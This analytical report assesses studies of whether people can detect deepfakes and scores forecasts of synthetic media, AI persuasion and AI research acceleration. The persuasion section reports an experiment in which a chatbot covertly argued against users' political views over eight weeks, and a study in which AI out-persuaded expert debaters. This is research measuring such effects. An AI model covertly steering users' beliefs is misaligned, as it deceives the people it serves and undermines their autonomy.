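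The studies don't all measure the same thing. In Somoray and colleagues' review, 19 studies asked people directly whether an item was fake, and 13 used rating scales. In one study that used a scale, viewers rated a deepfake 3.70 out of 7 for authenticity and a real video 4.18, which can't be converted into a detection rate. Another study discarded every "no idea" answer, 14% of the total, and gave half credit for "rather real" or "rather fake". In Groh, Epstein and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a correct answer given with 82% confidence scored 0.82. A study's average also depends on how many fakes of each kind it includes. In one experiment, viewers correctly judged 91.3% of face swaps and 52.6% of lip-syncs.

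*As Good as a Coin Toss*, by Di Cooke and three colleagues, avoids some of these problems because it tested several media in one experiment. Its 1,276 participants gave about 124,000 answers and were right 51.2% of the time. Accuracy was 49.4% for still images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. The last figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because people chose among four answers for those clips (all real, fake picture, fake sound, or both fake) instead of two.

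The choice of items within a medium mattered about as much as the medium itself. People correctly judged 46.6% of face images and 54.7% of landscapes. They were correct on 55.3% of audio clips in languages they spoke and 52.3% in languages they didn't. People who said they were highly familiar with deepfakes scored 51.9%, and those who said they were unfamiliar scored 51.1%.

All the fakes came from tools available before 2024, and Cooke and colleagues tried to match the average quality of what people were publishing online. They confirmed that the fakes they had collected were synthetic by finding visible flaws, which probably excluded some of the most convincing ones. They also repeatedly asked participants to go at their usual browsing speed. The result is good evidence that typical fakes from 2023 fooled people browsing at their usual speed, even when those people knew that some items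 were fake. It doesn't show how well they would have done if they had looked carefully.

### When each medium passed each test

The ranges below run, where possible, from the last clear failure of a leading system to the first pass.

A medium should also pass the unwarned test no later than the best-system test, because fakes that fool people who are looking for them should fool people who aren't. It should pass the typical-output test last, because typical output can't be more convincing than the best output.

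| Medium | Unwarned test | Best-system test | Typical-output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | By 2020, on one case | 2019 to 2022 | 2022 for GAN faces; not by January 2026 for ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 |
| Other still images | Not measured | Not by 2026 | About 2023 for people scrolling; not by 2026 for people looking carefully |
| Voice, short clips | By 2024, on real cases | 2022 to 2025 | Nearly by 2023 for people scrolling; not by July 2026 on the market as a whole |
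| Video | 2020 to 2023 for altered footage; not measured for fully generated video | 2026, for one kind of clip | About 2023 for people scrolling past altered footage; not by September 2026 for people looking carefully |

For portraits, the range runs from 2019, when full-size StyleGAN faces failed, to 2022, when StyleGAN2 faces passed. Thumbnails had already passed in 2019. Typical portraits later became easier to spot as synthetic, when general-purpose systems with a recognisable style replaced face-only GANs. For other subjects, the best generator in Tan and colleagues' 2026 experiment still fell short.

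The range for voice starts in 2022, when listeners in Microsoft's test rated its synthetic sentences as highly as human ones. It ends in 2025, when Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found that people were hardly more likely to call a cloned voice fake than a real one. The 2025 date is safer because the 2022 date relies on a preference test. The evidence for the unwarned test comes from the cloned Biden call and similar cases, but nobody measured how many people those fooled.

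The 2026 date for video depends on one result, LTX 2.3's in the DF26 experiment, which is based on only 107 answers. If that result was luck, no video system has yet passed the best-system test.

Video is further from passing the typical-output test. In January 2026, viewers still recognized Runway's unselected clips of faces, hands and human actions as synthetic more often than not. The same month, The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) reported that video models struggled with complex natural movement such as dance. Experiments with selected clips are less useful for this test. Xue and colleagues chose their final 42 clips from 58 candidates, partly by how hard pilot viewers had found them, so their average reflects that selection as well as the generators' ability.

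Video fooled unwarned viewers earlier, but only when it was altered footage. By 2020, the best research fakes fooled most viewers who knew to expect them, and by 2023, unwarned viewers were no more suspicious of a Tom Cruise deepfake than of real video. Weaker fakes of presidential speeches did draw suspicion in 2024, so the 2020 to 2023 dates apply only to good fakes.

### The forecasts and their errors

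Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Is Killing the Uncanny Valley and Our Grasp On Reality* summarised predictions that Sandra Upson wrote for Wired in late 2017. According to the summary, AI-generated media would look and sound completely real in 2018.

In September 2019, Metaculus posed the question *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video*, specifying video of at least 256 by 256 pixels. The median date from the 74 forecasters was 29 January 2023, and they gave a one-in-four chance that it would take until 2024 or later. The question closed to new forecasts at the end of 2021, and Metaculus has scheduled its resolution for 2031.

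On Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), 211 forecasters gave a 75% chance that such an attempt would make the front page of a major news source. The question resolved Yes.

Lyu (2025), the most recent of the four, wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning had already crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". The experiments support this for short clips and ordinary listeners, but the forecast in the title has no testable threshold.

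The next table lists these with the earlier forecasts that had a date or a probability. It leaves out questions that didn't depend on people being fooled, such as Scott Alexander's bet on image prompts. The "observed" column uses the test that best fits the forecaster's wording. For questions with a probability, the last column gives the Brier score.

| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Implied date | Observed | Error |
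|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | April 2016 | 63%: "Wait, is this video for real?" | By November 2017 | No | Brier 0.40 |
| Metaculus, two companion questions | April 2016 | 41% and 48%: realistic or beautiful AI work | By January 2019 and June 2017 | No to both | Brier 0.17 and 0.23 |
| 2016 survey | Mid-2016 | Speech that an expert can't tell from a voice actor's | 2025 | 2022–2025 for ordinary listeners; unproven for experts | 0–3 years too late; for experts, at least 1 too early |
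| 2016 survey | Mid-2016 | Song that passes for a particular artist's | 2027 | Not shown | Not due |
| 2016 survey | Mid-2016 | Realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | 2021, or still unmet | 7 years too late, or not due |
| Goodfellow | July 2017 | "Very plausible" YouTube fakes | July 2020 | 2020–2023, unwarned | 0–3 years too early |
| Slashdot, on Wired | December 2017 | AI media "looks and sounds completely real" | 2018 | 2026 for video, best-system | About 8 years too early |
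| Center for a New American Security | Mid-2018 | Fakes that fool "the untrained ear and eye" | By mid-2023 | 2020–2023, unwarned | About right |
| Li | 18 September 2019 | Easy tools for fakes the naked eye can hardly detect | 2021–2022 | Not by September 2026, typical-output | At least 4 years too early |
| Li | 20 September 2019 | Everyday people can make "perfectly real" fakes | March–September 2020 | Not by September 2026, typical-output | At least 6 years too early |
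| Metaculus | 2019–2021 | Realistic two-minute generated video | January 2023 | Leading system made eight-second clips in May 2025 | At least 2 years too early |
| 2019 survey | Late 2019 | The voice task, achieved in public | Late 2022 | 2022–2025 for ordinary listeners | 0–3 years too early |
| 2022 survey | Mid-2022 | The voice task | 2027 | 2022–2025 for ordinary listeners | 2–5 years too late |
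| 2022 and 2023 surveys | 2022, 2023 | The song task | 2027 and 2028 | Not shown | Not due |
| Manifold | During 2024 | 93%, then 66%, then 48%: realistic animal movement | Before 2025 | No | Brier 0.86, 0.44, 0.23 |
| Manifold | May 2025 | 23%: convincing call with a synthetic character | Before July 2025 | No | Brier 0.05 |
| Manifold | March 2026 | 68%: fast deepfakes of people that no method can detect | Before 2030 | Open | Not due |
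| Lyu | December 2025 | Ordinary people get fooled | 2026 | No threshold to test | Can't be scored |
| Crootof | June 2018 | A deepfake disturbs an election campaign and gets over 2 million views | End of 2018 | No known case | Wrong |
| Hwang | December 2018 | No significant deepfakes in the US elections | November 2020 | None | Right |
| Metaculus | December 2022 to end of 2023 | 75%: a damaging deepfake makes a front page | During 2023 | Yes | Brier 0.06 |
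| Manifold | 2024 | 26%: major deepfake scandal in the US election | November 2024 | Probably No | Brier 0.07 if No |

Forecasts in the press look too early, but for two of them that depends on the test. Goodfellow's forecast of three years and the Center for a New American Security's forecast of five were about right for altered footage shown to viewers who had not been warned. Under the best-system test, Goodfellow's forecast was about six years too early, and the Center's was about two years too early for voice and three for video.

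Li's first forecast, of two to three years, would also have been about right under the unwarned test, but that test doesn't fit what he said. Fakes that the naked eye can hardly detect would have to fool viewers who are looking for flaws. The forecast of completely real media in 2018 was too early under every test, though only by about two years under the unwarned one.

The 2016 survey's median forecast for voice was close if the listener is an ordinary person rather than the expert the survey specified. Nobody has shown that a machine can do the task with an expert listening, and the median date has already passed. The forecast may also have been close partly by luck, because many respondents seem to have given ten years as a default answer.

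These forecasts can't show whether surveys of researchers were more accurate than statements to the press, because the two groups forecast different media. Every dated forecast specifically about voice came from surveyed researchers, and nearly every forecast about video came from people talking to journalists or from users of forecasting platforms. The platform users' video forecasts were also too early, even though no press interview shaped their answers. Video may have been harder to forecast than voice, whoever was asked. On the 2016 video question, the crowd's combined forecast did much better than its average member, scoring 46.5 on the measure that Metaculus uses to compare participants with each other, so the typical participant did even worse than the 63% suggests.

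The researchers' own answers about voice got worse over time. The 2019 median falls at the start of the observed range, the 2016 median at its end, and the 2022 median two years after it. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2027 as the 2022 median for the voice, song and scene tasks, one year later than the date it gives for all three from the 2016 survey. He suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard task. If so, an answer of five or ten years would have looked good in 2016 but poor in 2022, when some of the tasks were months away or already done.

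The platforms' probabilities are too few to grade. The three 2016 questions, the 2023 question about damage and the video-call question have an average Brier score of 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Adding the animal question raises the average to 0.22 if we use its price in September 2024, but to 0.30, worse than always saying 50%, if we use its price soon after Sora appeared.

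### The 2023 scoring of the 2016 survey

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023), Patrick L., a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the survey's forecasts for all 32 tasks. He counted a task as feasible only if somebody had publicly done it within six and a half years of the survey, which allowed five and a half years for the forecast and one for building the system. He judged that ten tasks were feasible, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' overall Brier score was 0.21.

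He used the answers of respondents who had named years, and rounded down. If the median respondent gave a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten, the forecast at five and a half years counted as 10%. The published score can be rebuilt from his table:

(6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21

Six tasks scored 0.81 each because they happened despite a forecast of 10%, and together they account for about 70% of the total score. The seven tasks with a forecast of 50% scored 0.25 each, and the forecasts for the other 19 were nearly right.

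Patrick L. then checked whether the researchers' dates were generally too early or too late. Their score of 0.21 would have worsened to 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times later and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times sooner, so they showed no general lean in either direction.

This comparison has almost no bearing on synthetic media. For the voice, song and scene tasks, the median forecasts were a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten. Dividing those times by 1.5 gives 3.3 and 6.7 years, so the forecast at five and a half years would still have been 10%. Multiplying them by 1.5 could only have lowered it. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from the other 29 tasks.

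Patrick L. marked the voice task as unmet, as did Alexander in a separate grading the same year. He marked the video task as met, but under the label "Generate video from a photograph". The survey had instead asked for a realistic video of a scene from a new angle, built from an existing video of that scene. Animating a photograph doesn't require getting the scene's layout right, so a system that could do it might still have failed the survey's task.

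Alexander described the task correctly and dated its completion to 2021. But later in the same essay, he marked it as unmet in a table comparing the 2022 survey with events. It is therefore unclear whether the 2016 researchers' forecast for this task was seven years too late or the task has still not been done.

The overall score depends on these verdicts. If the video task was unmet, the score falls to 0.19. If the video verdict stands and the voice task was also met, as Microsoft's 2022 result could justify, it rises to 0.24. Patrick L. had revised the score from 0.19 after readers changed his mind about two other tasks.

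A score of 0.21 is also only slightly better than the 0.215 that someone would have scored by putting 31%, the share that came true, on every task. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but the small difference means that the researchers' sense of which tasks would come sooner added very little. Patrick L. tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks and got 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers' ordering was therefore better than random, though by less than his single shuffle suggests.

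Repeating the exercise today wouldn't help with synthetic media. Ten years have passed, so his method would now assign a 50% probability to each of the voice, song and scene tasks. Each forecast would score 0.25 whatever the verdict, until the 90% dates arrive in 2031 for voice and 2036 for song and scene.

### How far the errors can be trusted

There are few forecasts, and they overlap. Li made two of them in one week, the three Metaculus questions from 2016 opened within five days of each other, and similar groups of researchers answered much the same questions in four rounds of surveys. Only forecasts whose dates have passed can be scored, and few of those have criteria that two people would apply in the same way.

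Journalists probably also preferred the more dramatic forecasts. Futurism's *Counting Down* led with the shorter of Li's two estimates, and WBUR (2019) presented the longer one as his earlier view. An expert who expected convincing fakes in ten or fifteen years would have made a duller story and may never have been quoted.

That makes it hard to assess Lyu's remark that quality in 2025 was far beyond what many experts had expected a few years before. Among the dated forecasts, only the later surveys on voice support him, and most of the video forecasts predicted more progress than occurred. Experts who expected less progress may not have published a date.

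"Very plausible" and "completely real" could each fit at least two of the three tests, and the choice of test moves the error by up to six years. A scorer could therefore make Goodfellow look prescient or foolish by choosing a different test. To limit this, the table relies on the forecaster's own words and anything he said about the audience, but another reader could reasonably disagree about several rows.

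The observed dates are probably late, because researchers need time to choose a generator, make clips, recruit people and publish, and they may not test the best system available. A pass in 2025 may reflect a capability that existed in 2023. This delay overstates the error of every forecast that looks too early and understates the error of those that look too late. It matters most for the voice forecasts, where the range is three years wide and the errors are no larger than that. It doesn't explain the error in Li's forecasts, because people could still tell typical fakes from real video in 2026.

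Viewers have also become more suspicious. Jacy, who wrote the animal question on Manifold, chose not to make its viewer test a strict requirement because the result would depend on how much people were thinking about AI at the time. Someone who watched a good face swap in 2017 had little reason to suspect it, but by 2026 many people had learned to doubt even real footage. A forecaster in 2016 who pictured the viewers of that year was therefore predicting when fakes would pass an easier test than the one used in later experiments.

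## What the record suggests for forecasting other AI capabilities

The measured error of some forecasts varied by up to six years depending on which test was used to judge them. Forecasters of other AI capabilities can therefore learn more from how people worded their questions about synthetic media than from whether the predicted dates were early or late. New evidence from 2026 on persuasion and AI research shows whether the same lessons hold elsewhere.

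### A model question about generated video

Suppose a forecasting platform wants to know when generated video will pass the best-system test. Its question might read: "By 31 December 2028, will any publicly available system generate video of a person talking that viewers call fake no more often than real video?" That sentence leaves nearly everything open, so the resolution criteria have to settle these points:

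- **Judges:** adults recruited to match the population of one country, none of whom work in video or AI, judging 20 clips each.
- **Clips:** the testers name a library of real clips in advance and draw from it at random. They ask the generator for a match to each clip and keep the first result.
- **Share of fakes:** half, though viewers hear only that some clips are fake.
- **Sound and length:** ten seconds, with sound, played at most twice.
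- **Systems:** anything the public could use or download three months before the deadline, whether it starts from text or from a real picture.
- **Margin:** viewers may call the fakes fake up to five percentage points more often than the real clips, and the testers must have enough answers to rule out a larger gap.
- **No test:** if nobody runs a test on these terms, the platform cancels the question.

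Most of these terms address problems in earlier questions and experiments. The last one avoids the ambiguity of the 2016 Metaculus questions, which may have resolved No only because nobody ran a test. Drawing at random avoids the kind of selection that Xue and colleagues used, and keeping the first result follows Runway's practice.

An even mix of real and fake clips matches viewers' expectations. Participants in the DF26 test by Shykula and colleagues tended to call about 15 of their 30 clips real, which was the true number, though nobody had told them. If viewers assume an even mix, a very different share of real clips could push them to change their answers to match that assumption.

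Question writers are more likely to leave out the comparison with real clips than any other term. They may ask only whether viewers catch fewer than half of the fakes. Six of the ten generator settings in DF26 would have met that rule, but for five of those six, viewers called the generated clips fake at least nine percentage points more often than real ones.

### How many answers the test needs

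Nobody can prove that two rates are exactly equal, which is why the question needs a margin. A standard formula gives the number of answers. Suppose viewers really do call fake and real clips fake equally often, at a rate F. The testers want an 80% chance of correctly resolving Yes, and at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose true gap is as large as the margin m. They then need

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2F(1 − F) / m²

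answers about fakes and the same number about real clips. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The table uses the lowest false alarm rate among the large 2026 video tests (24%, from DF26) and one close to the highest (40%).

| Margin | Answers of each kind if F = 24% | Answers of each kind if F = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 230 | about 300 |
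| 5 points | about 900 | about 1,190 |
| 2 points | about 5,600 | about 7,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. The formula also assumes a true gap of zero. If the true gap is two points, it is only three points below a five-point margin, so a test with a 40% false alarm rate needs about 3,300 answers of each kind.

Answers about the same clip are correlated, since most viewers will spot a fake with a melting ear. If each clip gets k answers, and a share r of the variation in answers comes from differences between clips, testers should multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)r. With three answers per clip and an assumed r of 0.1, the factor is 1.2. The model question then needs about 1,430 answers about fakes and 1,430 about real clips, or 143 viewers judging 20 clips each. It also needs about 480 different clips of each kind, which may be harder to get than the viewers.

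Adding viewers can't make up for having too few clips. Sarfraz and colleagues had 87 people judge six Veo 3 clips, which gave 522 answers. With the same r of 0.1, the factor is 9.6, so those answers carried about as much information as 54 independent ones.

### The average system and the best system

No study from 2026 meets all the terms of the model question, but the DF26 answers show how much the result depends on which systems count. Viewers called 24.0% of real clips fake (276 of 1,150). In the next table, the gap is the difference from that rate, and the upper limit is the largest gap consistent with the data (the end of a one-sided 95% interval).

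| Systems counted | Fakes called fake | Gap | Upper limit | Within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten generator settings | 588 of 1,151 (51.1%) | 27.1 points | 30.3 points | No |
| The four commercial systems | 320 of 493 (64.9%) | 40.9 points | 45.0 points | No |
| Best commercial system (Veo 3.1) | 56 of 118 (47.5%) | 23.5 points | 31.3 points | No |
| Best system overall (LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame) | 27 of 107 (25.2%) | 1.2 points | 8.4 points | Yes on the measured gap, but too few answers to confirm |

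A question about the average system would clearly resolve No. A question about the best system would resolve Yes if the resolver went by the measured gap, or if the margin were ten points. The best system is open-source, so a question that covered only commercial services would also resolve No.

Correcting for the luck in picking the best of ten results raises LTX 2.3's upper limit to about 12.5 points, which would fail even the ten-point margin. To address this, the criteria could require two rounds of testing. The first would screen every system with a few hundred answers each, and the second would retest the most convincing system with new clips and the full number of answers.

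Whether a machine can pass as a person in conversation also depends on which system is tested. In a Turing test, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. If interrogators can't tell them apart, they choose the machine half the time. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They picked GPT-4o about 21% of the time and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, about 23%.

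The best system passed easily, but the four systems averaged 43%, which is a fail. Leaving out ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, raises the average to exactly 50%. A question about whether "AI" passes the Turing test could therefore resolve either way, depending on whether ELIZA is included.

### Persuasion: what AI can do and what it changes

In late 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). The forecast had no date, and it raised concern about elections, much as the early warnings about deepfakes had.

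By 2026 the part about persuasion had come true, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved ratings compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

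| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The human debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

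Here too, the result depends on the terms of the comparison. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A question about "superhuman persuasion" would resolve Yes or No depending on whether it included these limits. The version without limits is more relevant for judging risk, because people who use AI to persuade others would have no reason to slow it down.

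Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fit the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

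The covert campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Treated as votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the campaign's effect was 1 percentage point and the conversation's was 21. The 1-point effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the campaign's effect on the full attitude scale was barely statistically significant.

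Part of the difference is that the covert arguments often didn't reach people. Only a third of users had seen the chatbot mention basic income after five weeks, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of users still never saw a mention. The average effect of such a campaign is roughly

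average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people was about 0.068 standard deviations, and 0.51 × 0.068 gives the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues measured. The fact that only some people heard the argument therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference. The other factor of five comes from the argument's smaller effect on the people who did hear it. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

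Timing also explains some of the difference between the open and covert effects. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was nearly three times its average among users whose conversations had offered a chance to raise the subject in the final 24 hours. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 86% of their AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared five to ten months later. The open conversation's 21-point effect would shrink to about three points if it faded at the same rate.

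The experiment may overstate or understate how much a chatbot would persuade people in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would, but they also told the chatbot to be restrained. A company could train a model to argue harder, though users might then notice and leave. Even the restrained chatbot made users slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to recommend it.

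A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will change elections should ask separate questions about AI's ability, reach and lasting effect. The 2018 wager on deepfakes combined all three, so its outcome could not show which had fallen short. Reach can be very small. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

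The population average is the wrong measure for fraud, because one victim can be enough. The Hong Kong video call was much more like the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied than like eight weeks of passing remarks, so forecasts of AI-assisted fraud should give more weight to the laboratory results.

### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Forecasters usually treat a threshold as something observers can check once it has passed. AI developers have also written thresholds into their safety policies, and one now rests on a prediction. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models, includes a threshold concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

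In November 2026, Anthropic and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published several judgments on the matter within days of each other:

| Date | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus, first amendment | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold |
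| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share prospectus, second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected progress |

As Zinner points out, Anthropic's last two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses only Claude Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also takes in the progress that Anthropic expects from later models. In the second amendment, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold. It based that decision on its own forecast, citing its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and not on observations of current models.

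The observational evidence was close to the threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with the company's data and interviewed about 15 staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

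The threshold concerns the acceleration that AI causes, however, and other things can speed up research too. METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. Combining the two figures gives AI's own contribution:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the earlier pace

By the same calculation, the interval for the index runs from about 1.4 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with AI having doubled the pace or having fallen well short of that.

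The choice of systems matters here too. METR's figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Measuring AI's effect on research is harder than measuring whether people can spot fakes, because there is no baseline like the false alarm rate. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved its models in 2026 without AI, so the 80% is a judgment. The measurements may also get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

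There is still a good case for acting on a forecast. Safeguards take time to build, and people tend to notice that a threshold has been crossed only some time afterward, as they did with synthetic media. METR found no obvious bottleneck to research accelerating further over the next year, so Anthropic's expectation was reasonable. But a company that acts on forecasts will sometimes act far too soon. A company that prepared for perfect deepfakes based on Hao Li's shorter forecast would have been ready at least six years early.

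The larger problem is that outsiders can't score this forecast. Anthropic gave no probability or date with its determination, at least in the wording that Zinner quotes. The company makes the prediction and decides whether it has come true. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Anthropic put three versions of the policy that contains the threshold into effect between late April and early July 2026, so a forecasting question about it should name the version.

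METR's earlier reviews show why outside checks matter. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but did not agree that the models were clearly below the early-warning threshold.

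A company could make such a forecast scorable without revealing trade secrets. For example, it could give a 75% chance that an outside evaluator will find AI's own contribution to be at least a doubling in the first half of 2027. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.06 if the evaluator found that and 0.56 if it didn't. One score would prove little, but a series of them would show whether the company's expectations deserve the weight its policy gives them.

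### How forecasters did on other AI milestones

Most forecasts of convincing video were too early, while forecasts of what language models would do have mostly been too late. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, a mix of experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had outcomes. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to what AI later achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

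| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the probabilities that AI would do at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many such benchmark scores. Both the superforecasters and the experts were below that on all three. For the Olympiad, a yes-or-no event, the Brier scores are about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, worse than any synthetic media forecast in the earlier error table. The four questions are not independent, though, because the same improvement in language models probably decided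 them all.

In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checking predictions for the year set the low end of what to expect from AI at solving the Olympiad's hardest problem, because every model had failed it in 2025. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores. The high end was turning a one-paragraph request into a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best games of its kind, and the forecaster judged that AI had clearly not reached it. Forecasts about a contest with official marks are also much easier to resolve than forecasts about whether a game is good.

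The forecasts for AI research may also have been slightly late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development that many readers had thought too fast. That comparison relies on METR's central estimate. It would be weaker if the speed-up were nearer to 1.3, which METR would not find surprising.

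Video therefore looks like an exception among AI capabilities, but this may be partly because of the choice of test, since the press forecasts were much less wrong under the unwarned test. Developers' incentives may matter too. Developers train language models to do well on problems with checkable answers, which is close to what the benchmarks measure. They build video generators to make clips that customers like, and the clips people like best can be the easiest to recognise as generated, as with Grok Imagine in the DF26 experiment.

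Moving every forecast date earlier to correct for the errors on language models would be a mistake, because the same tournament participants were too optimistic about physical technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

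Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue, did better than the individual forecasters. Extrapolating a trend would have been difficult for synthetic media because researchers rarely repeated the same test on successive systems. An annual test using the model question's terms would provide the data needed. The participants' median forecast was also much more accurate than a typical participant's, as with the Metaculus crowd on the 2016 video question.

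Accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence of who is right on bigger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 and found almost no relationship. Someone who correctly predicted when voice clones would become convincing therefore deserves little extra trust on the chance of a disaster from AI.

### Reasons not to generalise

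Fooling people differs from most dangerous capabilities because people hardly get better at detecting fakes. Human eyes and ears are no better than they were in 2016, so a generator has to reach a roughly fixed level. Training can help people spot fakes, but few will take a course in it. Exposure can make people more suspicious, as it did in *Seeing is not believing*, but more suspicious people aren't necessarily better at telling fakes from real media.

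The capability needed for a successful cyberattack changes as defenders adopt AI. If an AI system can find flaws in a widely used program, the program's owners can run the same system and repair the flaws before an attacker uses them. A model that could break into most companies' networks today might fail against the same networks a year later. A forecaster therefore has to predict model progress, how fast defenders will adopt the new tools, and how many will neglect to. The slowest defenders matter more than the average ones because an attacker, like the fraudster on the video call, needs only one weak target.

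Making a biological weapon involves physical work. An AI system might give a novice correct instructions for growing a pathogen, but the novice still has to obtain materials, keep cultures alive and notice when something has gone wrong. The tournament's errors on hydrogen and carbon capture suggest that forecasters underestimate how long physical work takes, although building an industry differs from working in one laboratory. A forecaster who predicted earlier dates for every capability because language models had beaten expectations could be badly wrong about biological weapons.

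Testing is also much harder. Researchers can establish whether a video generator fools people by showing its videos to a few hundred volunteers, without hurting anyone. They can't release a pathogen or attack a working hospital to see whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they rely on substitutes such as written exams, simulated networks and supervised laboratory tasks. The gap between a substitute and the real event may be as large as the one between an open argument in an experiment and eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use. Companies will probably also rely more on expectations, as Anthropic did, because waiting to observe the harm is unacceptable.

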